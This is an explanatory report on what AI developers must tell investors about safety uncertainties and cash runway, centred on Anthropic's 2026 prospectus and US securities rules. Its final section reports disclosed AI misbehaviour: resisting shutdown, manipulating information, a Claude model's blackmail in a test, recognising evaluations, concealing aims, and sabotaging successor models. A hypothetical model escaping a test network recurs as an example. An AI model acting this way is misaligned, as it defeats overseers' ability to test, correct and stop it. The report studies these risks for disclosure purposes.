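# What AI developers disclose about safety uncertainties and how long their money will last

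## What is being disclosed, by whom and to whom?

Companies that build advanced AI models know more than outsiders do about how much harm their models could cause and how long their money will last. Investors, regulators and the public all have reason to want both kinds of information, but they rarely get the same documents. In the United States, securities law governs most of what a company must tell people who might buy its shares, while newer, less extensive AI safety laws govern some of what it must tell officials and the public. Securities law became much more important to AI in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and then Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time.

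Anthropic's prospectus, the document (Form S-1) a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before first selling shares to the public, contains an example of each kind of information. On safety, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic conceded it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Those capabilities are hard to identify because a test can have more than one explanation. If a model gives no useful help when testers check before release whether it could, say, help someone design a biological weapon, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged new models could arrive too quickly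 for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

A safety-relevant uncertainty is something a developer does not know about its models or safeguards that could change how much harm the models cause. For example, a developer might test whether its model will break into a test network, see no break-in, and be unable to tell whether the test was good enough to provoke one. If the model had broken in, that would be a known danger instead of an uncertainty. The developer can still usefully disclose what it tried and how far it trusts the result.

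Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. It agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which it expected in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports these figures from the prospectus. Such a contract is a purchase commitment, an agreement to buy goods or services in future years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay for its Google, Amazon and Microsoft cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage". So if customers use Claude less than Anthropic expected, its income falls while most of its computing bill stays the same.

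### Runway, net burn and what counts as material

Funding runway is how long a company can meet its obligations from the money it has or can count on. The usual shorthand is a division:

runway = cash ÷ net burn

Net burn is the cash a company pays out minus the cash it receives over a period. A hypothetical developer has $24 billion in the bank, pays out $3 billion a month and takes in $2 billion. Its net burn is $1 billion a month, so its runway is 24 months. If revenue is 25% lower, at $1.5 billion a month, and costs stay the same, net burn rises to $1.5 billion a month and the runway falls by a third, to 16 months.

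The division also assumes that net burn will stay constant, which is often a bad assumption for AI developers. Suppose the same company, with its revenue back at $2 billion, has signed a computing contract that adds $1 billion a month starting in the seventh month. It burns $6 billion in the first six months, then $2 billion a month, and runs out of cash after 15 months. Dividing its current cash by its current net burn still gives 24 months. Calculating the correct figure requires the company's schedule of purchase commitments.

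A company that takes in more cash than it pays out has no net burn, so the formula gives no date when its money will run out. Anthropic may be in that position, since thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. But it has also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal, compared with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

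Net burn is also easy to confuse with net loss, which can include charges that use no cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that came from non-cash accounting charges on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and similar instruments, whose value rose as the company's did.

Under securities law, information is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in a decision. The courts have refined this test, but it still concerns what matters to investors, which can differ from what matters for AI safety. For example, a flaw in a model might help criminals defraud strangers in a way that nobody could trace back to the developer. That flaw would matter a great deal to the victims and perhaps very little to the share price. A six-month delay to a data centre, by contrast, could be material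 to shareholders and harmless to everyone else.

Chakravorti (2026) complains about this gap in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. He finds that Anthropic wrote at length about what could go wrong for its shareholders but little about what could go wrong for everyone else, and he argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The word count alone doesn't prove much, since companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the IPO specialist Jay Ritter told CBS News. But the complaint about the audience seems right, because a prospectus exists to inform people deciding whether to buy shares, and a company can do that while leaving other people's questions unanswered.

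### Five channels

Information about safety and money leaves a developer by several routes. The table describes them mainly as they work in the United States.

| Channel | Who reads it | Who checks it | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public filings: the prospectus, then annual and quarterly reports | Anyone, but mostly investors, analysts and journalists | Auditors check the financial statements; underwriters (the banks selling the shares) investigate the company before a listing; SEC staff may review the filing and ask for changes | Investors can sue; the SEC can bring a case; prosecutors can step in if someone lied deliberately |
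| Private investor documents: presentations, forecasts, accounts shown during a funding round | Invited investors and lenders, usually under a duty of confidence | The investors and their advisers, as far as the company lets them look | Anti-fraud law still applies and investors can sue, but outsiders may never hear of it |
| System cards (published reports on one model's tests, capabilities and safeguards) and risk reports (which cover a developer's models together) | Anyone, but mostly researchers, customers and journalists | Mostly the developer itself; outside evaluators check some parts, usually by invitation | Lost trust; possible claims for deception; fines where an AI safety law covers the statement |
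| Reports to governments: incident reports, risk assessments, results of tests before release | Officials, often in confidence | The agency that receives them, if it has the staff and the access | Penalties under whichever law requires the report; usually little if the report was voluntary |
| Leaks | Anyone who follows the press | Journalists, who compare sources and ask the company | A correction, perhaps; the company rarely answers for a statement it did not make |

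Public filings carry the heaviest legal consequences, but the checks on them beforehand are limited. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Auditors give an opinion on the financial statements but not on whether a company has described the weaknesses of its safety tests fairly, and their opinion does not cover the 93 pages on risk in Anthropic's 335-page filing. System cards tend to give much more technical detail about a model and to expose the company to less legal risk if that detail is misleading.

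SEC staff could read a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for almost five months before ordinary investors could see the public version. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted the draft confidentially, and the public version followed on 26 October. Investors then had 24 days before trading began, and the document kept changing during that time. On 2 November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results, including a $567 million operating loss after a $974 million operating profit the quarter before. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the first trade.

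Disclosures to investors can also reach the public through the press. OpenAI told investors that it expects revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. The press obtained these figures, which appear in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian report drawing on the Financial Times. The article omits the assumptions behind the forecast and probably any warnings that came with it.

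One company's filing can also reveal another company's finances. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while Anthropic's draft was still confidential, pieced together the company's finances from announced funding rounds, investor material that had reached the press, and a competitor's prospectus (almost certainly SpaceX's) that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Augment or its affiliates hold a position in Anthropic, so it had an interest in the conclusions, but its method shows how much outsiders could learn about a private developer's finances. Outsiders have fewer such sources for safety uncertainties, because no supplier has to report them in its own accounts.

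### Who stands where in December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) reported the next day that investors had bought a final total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Earlier news reports gave a total of $81.3 billion because they left out 147 million extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Anthropic also sold about $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Some of these buyers also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, so they know part of its computing bill from their own contracts.

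Ordinary shareholders know less, and they have little power to act on what they learn. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors. The seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of the seven directors. An ordinary shareholder who reads something alarming in a filing can sell, or sue if the company misled them, but cannot expect to outvote the people in charge.

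SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the underwriters' extra shares. It owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, so xAI reports to investors as part of a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Google, Microsoft and Meta also develop AI within larger businesses, and have been listed since 2004, 1986 and 2012 respectively. All four companies file regular reports, but each judges what is material against its whole business. A safety problem or computing bill that would threaten a stand-alone laboratory may look small beside Google's advertising income, so investors may learn little about the AI part.

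OpenAI is still private. On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company now aims to go public in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, having dropped an earlier target of $30 billion because of weak demand. It had not completed the round as of 1 December. SEC staff can review the draft prospectus, prospective investors see whatever OpenAI chooses to show them, and everyone else depends on its published safety reports and the press.

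Most smaller private laboratories have not drafted a prospectus. They raise money from venture investors and larger companies, and their finances leak less often because fewer reporters look into them. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, however, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and report under its listing rules, so an investor comparing them with Anthropic has to compare documents written to different requirements.

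### Why safety and money belong in one discussion

Safety measures can delay revenue while expenses continue. Suppose the invented developer with $24 billion postpones a model that would have brought in an extra $0.5 billion a month. Four months of further testing would cost it $2 billion, or two months of runway at its current burn, which its managers could probably accept. With only $4 billion in the bank, the same delay would use up half the runway, and they might be tempted to cut the testing short. This suggests that a developer short of money will take more chances with safety, but the hypothesis is untested and there are reasons to doubt it. A serious accident could drive customers away, in which case caution would pay for itself, and a well-funded developer may have won its funding by promising growth that leaves no time for delays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said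 on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary over safety and would not bend to business pressure, then added that its stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The remark about resolve fits the hypothesis, while the promise not to bend implies that money should make no difference, and neither is evidence of what the company would do if cash ran short. Safety concerns may also affect a developer's finances. OpenAI gave growing doubts about the safety of AI models as one of its reasons for postponing its listing, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026), and the postponement leaves it relying on private investors and lenders for longer.

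## What must a listed company say about risks and known trends?

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its risks, its cash needs and the developments its managers expect to change its results. Most of these duties come from Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the written parts of a company's filings. They apply to the prospectus and, after the listing, to the annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). The rules described here do not mention AI, so a developer has to work out which of its safety problems and computing bills they cover. The SEC proposed changes to several of these rules in 2026 but had adopted none as of late November.

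### Risk factors

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss, in plain English, the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. It must explain concisely how each risk affects the company or the shares. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front, according to myctrl.tools' copy of the rule, *17 CFR 229.105(b)*. Warnings that would fit almost any company go at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

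Item 105 sets no minimum likelihood or time limit for the risks a company lists. A developer can therefore list a catastrophe caused by its models next to the loss of a large customer, without ranking them or giving a probability for either. A reader then can't tell which one the managers worry about more.

In 2020, the SEC tried to make these sections shorter and more specific. Its *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* replaced the phrase "most significant factors" with "material factors". National Law Review quotes the SEC's expectation that companies would write less generic and possibly shorter risk factors as a result. Anthropic's 93 pages don't fit that expectation very well. One reason is that risk factors also serve as a legal defence. A Lexis Practice Advisor guide describes them as cautionary language that helps a company answer claims that its forecasts misled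 investors. A company can add a page of warnings at almost no cost and might be sued over a missing warning, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything.

### Management's discussion

Item 303 covers management's discussion, where managers explain the company's results and finances. The SEC's main guidance, *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (1989), describes the discussion's purpose as letting investors see the company "through the eyes of management", and the SEC's *Interpretive Release* (2003) repeats the phrase. The SEC put a version of this idea into Item 303 itself when it rewrote the rule in November 2020. Its explanation of the rewrite, *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), states that a discussion meeting the requirements should better allow an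 investor to view the company from management's perspective.

The rule requires less than the phrase suggests. Managers have to disclose what is material and falls under one of Item 303's headings, but they don't have to publish their board papers or internal forecasts. Three of those headings matter most for AI developers.

The liquidity and capital resources section is the most relevant to how long a company's money will last. In it, managers must analyse the company's "ability to generate and obtain adequate amounts of cash to meet its requirements", in the words of the SEC staff manual reproduced in Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Position and Results of Operations*. The analysis must cover the twelve months after the end of the latest reporting period and, separately, the time beyond. Managers must also describe material cash requirements, where the money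 will come from, and what the company will do about any material shortfall. This duty covers purchase commitments for computing capacity. When the SEC rewrote the rules in 2020, one commenter asked it to limit the duty to cash needs outside normal operations, but the SEC refused because ordinary operations can also create material cash needs.

But in the same rewrite, the SEC dropped a useful requirement that companies publish a table of their contractual obligations, sorted by when payment fell due. Some commenters had wanted to keep the table. Managers must still give the type of each material obligation and the period it covers, but they can do so in prose and choose the periods themselves. That makes it harder to compare two developers' computing bills year by year and to work out how long their money will last.

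Item 303 also requires managers to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect revenue or income materially. If they know of events that are reasonably likely to change the relationship between costs and revenues, they must disclose that change too. They must also explain past changes in results "in quantitative and qualitative terms", and companies often find the quantitative part difficult. National Law Review's *A Practical Fix for a Common MD&A SEC Comment?* describes a company whose operating income fell by $221.8 million. The company gave figures for two causes that together explained $121.4 million, but did not break down the remaining $100 million or so. When SEC staff objected, it replied that it could not reliably separate causes such as pricing and sales volume. A developer could give a similar answer if asked how much of a quarter's weak revenue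 came from a safety delay and how much from a competitor's new model.

The third heading, critical accounting estimates, covers figures in the accounts that depend heavily on judgement. Suppose a developer owns $30 billion of chips and servers. It records $5 billion of depreciation a year if it expects them to last six years, and $7.5 billion if it expects four. Managers must explain why the estimate is uncertain and, where the information is material and reasonably available, how much the reported figure would change under different assumptions. Securities law therefore already requires some managers to quantify their own uncertainty, but this rule applies only to estimates in the accounts. It doesn't cover a developer's estimate of how likely its testers are to miss a dangerous capability.

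### The going-concern assessment

Under ASC 205-40, an accounting standard set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board rather than the SEC, managers must assess whether it is probable that the company will be unable to meet its obligations as they fall due within one year of issuing its financial statements. They must do this for both annual and interim statements. "Probable" here means likely to occur. The standard gives no percentage, but accountants commonly read it as roughly 70% to 80%.

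Managers first make the assessment without counting any plans they have not fully put into effect. If the company fails this assessment, there is "substantial doubt" about its ability to continue, and managers then consider whether their plans would remove it. A plan counts only if they will probably carry it out and it will probably work. Spending cuts can count once the board has approved them. Raising money from investors who have not committed usually can't, because the company does not control their decision. If the plans remove the doubt, the company must still disclose its cause and describe the plans. If they don't, the company must state in its accounts that substantial doubt exists.

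A developer can pass this assessment and still have a serious problem soon afterwards. The invented developer with $24 billion in cash would run out of money after 15 months under its new computing contract. If its financial year ends on 31 December and it issues its accounts on 1 March, the assessment runs to the following 1 March, 14 months after the year-end, and the money runs out at the end of that month. The accounts therefore contain no warning, and the twelve-month part of management's discussion doesn't cover the shortfall either. Investors would learn of it only from the discussion of the period beyond twelve months, which makes that discussion especially important for a company with large commitments. If revenue were 10% lower, the cash would run out in mid-February, within the assessment period, and managers would have to consider their plans.

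### When managers must disclose an uncertainty

The hardest judgement under Item 303 concerns things that may or may not happen. The 1989 guidance set out a test in two steps for any trend, demand, commitment, event or uncertainty that managers know about:

1. Managers assess whether it is likely to come to fruition. If they determine that it is not reasonably likely to occur, they need not disclose it.
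2. If they cannot make that determination, they must assume that it will happen and evaluate the consequences objectively. They must then disclose it unless they determine that a material effect on the company's finances or results is not reasonably likely.

Under this wording, managers can't withhold something just because they are unsure whether it will happen, and their conclusions must be objectively reasonable when they reach them. The 1989 guidance gives the example of a company that environmental officials have named as potentially responsible for cleaning up three waste sites. The company doesn't yet know how much the work will cost, how much other polluters will pay or whether its insurance applies. Because its managers cannot rule out a material effect, they must disclose the matter and quantify it as far as reasonably practicable.

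Some companies complained that the second step forced them to prove a negative. The SEC responded in 2020 by restating the test. Managers must disclose an event that is likely to happen and reasonably likely to have a material effect, and need not disclose one that is remote. When an event falls between the two, or managers cannot assess its likelihood, they should disclose it if it would be reasonably likely to have a material effect were it to happen and a reasonable investor would consider that omitting it significantly altered the mix of information available. The SEC presented this as a clarification, but it seems a little narrower than the 1989 test, since managers now look for a reason to disclose rather than a reason not to.

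The SEC has declined to say what percentage counts as "reasonably likely". It said in 2002 that the threshold is lower than "more likely than not", so an event can qualify with a probability below 50%. The threshold is higher than "remote", which also has no set percentage.

Courts use a different test to decide whether information about a possible future event is material. It comes from *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The court held that materiality depends on balancing the probability of the event against its expected magnitude for the company. People often write this as a multiplication:

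expected effect = probability × magnitude

Multiplying probability by magnitude shows how the tests differ, though the court in *Basic* spoke only of balancing them. Under *Basic*, a large enough magnitude can make up for a very small probability. Item 303 doesn't allow this, because managers can stop at the first step once they conclude that the event is remote. In 2020, a commenter asked the SEC to adopt the *Basic* test for Item 303, and the SEC refused.

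As a result, an improbable catastrophe for an AI developer can be material and still not count as a known uncertainty. Companies tend to describe such a catastrophe in the risk factors rather than in management's discussion, where managers would have to explain its consequences for revenue and cash. The risk factors have the most standard wording in the filing, and managers don't have to say there how likely they think the catastrophe is.

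There is a good argument that this is the wrong result for some safety-relevant uncertainties. If a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability, finds nothing and doesn't trust the test, its managers may be unable to say whether harm is remote. Under the 1989 wording, they would have to assume that the harm will occur and consider its effects. The requirement covers only particular uncertainties that managers know of, so general awareness that AI might go badly wrong probably isn't enough. The 2020 release also warns against "unnecessarily speculative information". But an inconclusive test of a named capability in a model that brings in much of a company's revenue is fairly specific. It resembles the waste sites, where the managers knew about the problem but not its size.

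### A six-week halt

Suppose the invented developer doesn't have the extra computing contract. A model in training breaks out of a test network, and the developer stops the training run, its largest, for six weeks. Its contract for computing capacity costs $100 million a week whether or not the run continues, and it can't use the chips for anything else at short notice. The finished model was going to bring in an extra $500 million a month.

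The halt has already happened, so the company's managers only need to estimate its effect, not its likelihood. The company pays $600 million for capacity that stands idle, and will have to buy six more weeks of it to finish the run. The model arrives six weeks late, which costs about $0.7 billion in revenue. The total of $1.3 billion is probably material, because it is more than a tenth of the $12 billion that the company burns in a year and shortens its runway by more than a month. The managers should describe the halt in management's discussion, both as an event that changes the relationship between costs and revenues and as a drain on liquidity.

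The managers also don't know whether six weeks will be enough. If their engineers can't yet explain why the model broke out, the managers can't reasonably conclude that a longer halt is remote, so they have to consider what it would cost. A six-month halt would mean $2.6 billion of idle capacity and $3 billion of lost revenue, a total of $5.6 billion, or nearly a quarter of the company's cash. An investor would surely want to know this, so the managers should disclose that the halt could last longer and how that would affect cash. Writing only that the company "expects to resume training shortly" would leave out that uncertainty.

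Now suppose the managers believe there is a 1 in 200 chance that the finished model will help someone carry out an attack that wipes out the company's entire market value of $200 billion. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives $1 billion, close to the cost of the six-week halt. A court applying *Basic* could well find this possibility material. Under Item 303, the managers could call it remote and leave it out of management's discussion if they had reasonable grounds for the 1 in 200 estimate. Their position would be weaker if the estimate was a guess that their own safety staff disputed. A chief executive who had told journalists that such an attack was quite likely would also find it hard to defend calling it remote in a filing.

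Investors might not learn of the halt for some time. American law does not generally require companies to announce material news at once. Form 8-K, which companies use to report news between regular reports, lists the events that require a filing, and a stopped training run is not among them. Nasdaq's rules require companies to disclose material information promptly, but investors generally can't sue a company for breaking them. A halt that began early in a quarter could be over before the next quarterly report described it.

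### Liability for false or missing statements

The consequences of saying nothing, or of saying something misleading, depend heavily on whether the developer does so in a prospectus or in a later report.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one that was required by the rules or needed to keep the statement from being misleading. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly and had reasonable grounds to believe what the document said, and auditors are liable only for the parts they certified. Investors must be able to trace their shares to the registration statement, but they usually don't have to prove that they read it. If the developer sold 500 million shares at $50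 and they were worth $35 when investors sued, damages could reach $7.5 billion, less any part of the fall that the defendants could prove had another cause.

Investors can sue under Section 11 if a prospectus leaves out a known uncertainty that the rules required the company to state. *Panther Partners v. Ikanos* (2012) is probably the closest case to an AI safety problem. Ikanos, a chipmaker, had learned of defects in chips it had sold to two customers that together provided 72% of its revenue. Before it knew how many would fail, it sold shares with a prospectus that warned only in general terms that complex products often contain defects. The federal appeals court in New York let the investors' case go ahead despite that warning, finding that they had plausibly described a known uncertainty that Item 303 required Ikanos to disclose.

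After the listing, most investors who buy on the market have to use Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud. These claims are much harder to win because investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially misleading statement, that they relied on it (usually through the market price), and that it caused their loss.

For years, courts disagreed about whether omitting something Item 303 required could amount to fraud under this rule. The Supreme Court agreed to decide the question in a case about the contractor Leidos, the subject of Bloomberg Law's *When Rules Collide* (2017), but the parties settled before it ruled. It decided the question in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened that business. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings.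 When it later announced a drop in storage contracts, its share price fell 41%, and the investment firm Moab sued.

The court ruled unanimously that "pure omissions," meaning silence on a subject, are not actionable under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. Half-truths, which are statements that leave out something needed to make them accurate, can still lead to liability. The court illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake and a child who tells them he had dessert. It also pointed out that Congress had made companies liable for pure omissions in Section 11.

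The developer that halted its training run could therefore lose billions if it said nothing about the halt in its prospectus. If it said nothing in an annual report a year later, investors would probably not have a claim under Rule 10b-5. They could sue over the half-truth if that report said the next model was on schedule. The SEC can enforce Item 303 in either case, but it has limited staff and thousands of companies to watch. The ruling gives a listed company some reason to say less about a difficult subject, since any statement it makes could be misleading.

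A risk factor can be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Eth and Greer (2024) note in *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* that companies include these warnings in nearly every public filing and press release, which gives investors many to challenge. In 2018 Google found a software fault that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors in quarterly reports that its risk factors, which described such problems as things that could happen, had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court in California let investors sue, even though Google had fixed the fault before the reports came out. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

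In the other case, Facebook had warned that outsiders could improperly access user data and that this could harm its business. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The appeals court let the claim proceed in 2023, even though the misuse had not visibly harmed Facebook's business by the time of the warning. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and then dismissed it without deciding it. Other courts have been less receptive to such claims. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee treated risk factors as statements about the future that a reasonable investor wouldn't read as a report on the present. The Alphabet and Facebook rulings came before any trial, so the judges had to assume that the investors' allegations were true.

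Some lawyers have since suggested that companies state at the start of the risk factors that any past events are only examples and that the section doesn't indicate whether a risk has already occurred. That might help in court, but it would make the section less informative. If an AI developer's model has already broken out of a test network, a simpler remedy is to say so, instead of warning that a model could break out.

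### Forecasts and the safe harbour

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limits private lawsuits over companies' forecasts. Investors can't win such a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and included meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew it was false. This safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares for the first time has few independent analysts following it and no record of public forecasts for investors to judge it by, while its owners have an unusually strong motive to promise too much.

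That exclusion matters here because any statement about how long a company's money will last is a forecast. A company going public must discuss known trends and its long-term cash needs under Item 303, but the safe harbour doesn't cover a voluntary forecast such as "our cash will last until mid-2029". The company still has two weaker protections. Courts apply an older doctrine, "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, and Rule 175, an SEC rule from 1979, protects forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Most lawyers would still advise leaving the figure out. The same company can show detailed forecasts to private investors, as OpenAI did with its revenue figures for 2027, so public investors, who have less access to management, may also get fewer numbers.

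### What the 2026 proposals would change

In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, according to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). The proposal that followed in November deals with executive pay, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing requirements remain in effect for now. A proposal from May 2026 would matter far more to newly listed AI developers.

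Under that proposal, a company would have to provide full disclosure only if the shares held by outside investors were worth at least $2 billion and it had been filing reports for at least 60 months, up from 12. All other companies could use lighter rules. According to National Law Review, these companies could, among other things, omit risk factors from annual and quarterly reports and cover two years instead of three in management's discussion. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) lists Item 303, but not Item 105, among the rules it would amend. It would keep the duty to include risk factors in a prospectus and change the forms for later reports.

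Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* gives the SEC's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would qualify for the lighter rules, though they account for only about 6.5% of the market value held by outside investors. In his comment letter, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) points out that the 60-month condition would also let some very large companies qualify. He gives the example of GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion of shares held by outside investors, which separated from General Electric too recently to meet the condition. SpaceX and Anthropic would be in the same position. Under the proposal, neither would have to include risk factors in its annual reports until after the start of 2031, however large it became.

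Companies might include risk factors even if they didn't have to. The safe harbour for forecasts depends partly on meaningful warnings, and a company that dropped its risk factors would have to put those warnings somewhere else. Separate proposals would let companies use a short registration form soon after listing. That form brings existing reports into the new registration statement, so Section 11 could apply to them too. A developer that planned to sell more shares would therefore have a reason to keep its reports complete.

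Another proposal from May would allow companies to report every six months instead of every quarter. In *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026), Cahill expects the SEC to adopt the rules despite considerable opposition. The change would double the time in which the developer with the stopped training run could begin and end a halt before any regular report mentioned it. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final rules on some of these matters in early 2027, but says the SEC has yet to propose meaningful changes to investors' lawsuits. Corso's *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (2026) reports that Atkins has suggested protecting companies from suits for failing to report how highly publicised events affect their businesses. An accident involving a well-known AI model could easily be such an event, and investors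 would know about it without learning from the company what it had cost.

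## What have AI developers told investors about safety?

Anthropic has probably told investors more about AI safety than any other developer, mostly in the risk factors of its prospectus. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of about 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for Quantinuum (a quantum computer maker), and 15,600 for Meta when it listed in 2012. Because Quantinuum's risk factors are also long, length alone is weak evidence of how much a company has disclosed about AI safety.

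The subject also appears outside the risk factors, on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic explains there that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times and warns, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

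In their letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that AI is so powerful that it "can be used for ill as well as good", according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Ekonomist's Turkish-language *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) reports that the founders also consider it their personal responsibility to help the world understand the risks and to prevent or reduce those that come from Anthropic's own models. Investors can learn something about the founders' intentions from this statement, but it is too broad for anyone to check later.

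Anthropic also describes the "Powerful AI" it is trying to build, which it expects to outperform the best human experts at nearly all mental work, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Working for weeks without supervision would be part of such a system's value, but Anthropic warns in the risk factors that it is also one of the conditions under which AI could become catastrophic.

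### Warnings about what could happen

Anthropic's broadest warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists inside the company too. According to Hindustan Times's summary, the warning applies if people misuse AI systems or turn them into weapons, or if the systems are copied or operate with a high degree of autonomy. These conditions cover events as different as a terrorist using a model to design a disease and a model that nobody can switch off.

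The warnings about misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against what its developer or user intended, are more specific. Anthropic told investors that advanced models could try to resist shutdown, hide or manipulate information, and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, which describes an earlier draft, points out that Anthropic presented these as possibilities although similar things had already happened. In 2025, for example, a Claude 4 model attempted blackmail in a test scenario. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledges in the public version that AI models, including its own, have already behaved in this way, which makes it harder to attack the warning as a half-truth.

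Anthropic also disclosed that models may recognise when they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100 give good evidence of how it behaves when it does not detect a test, and the testers may not know which 100 those are. Better behaviour in tests could therefore mean that a model is safer or only that it is better at recognising tests.

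Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Anthropic also warned that new abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic (2026). In that case, it might have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

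Other warnings concern AI that helps to develop AI. Anthropic says its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could introduce a flaw into its successor and weaken the research meant to find it. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Mills adds that models working on their own might produce work faster than human reviewers can monitor it.

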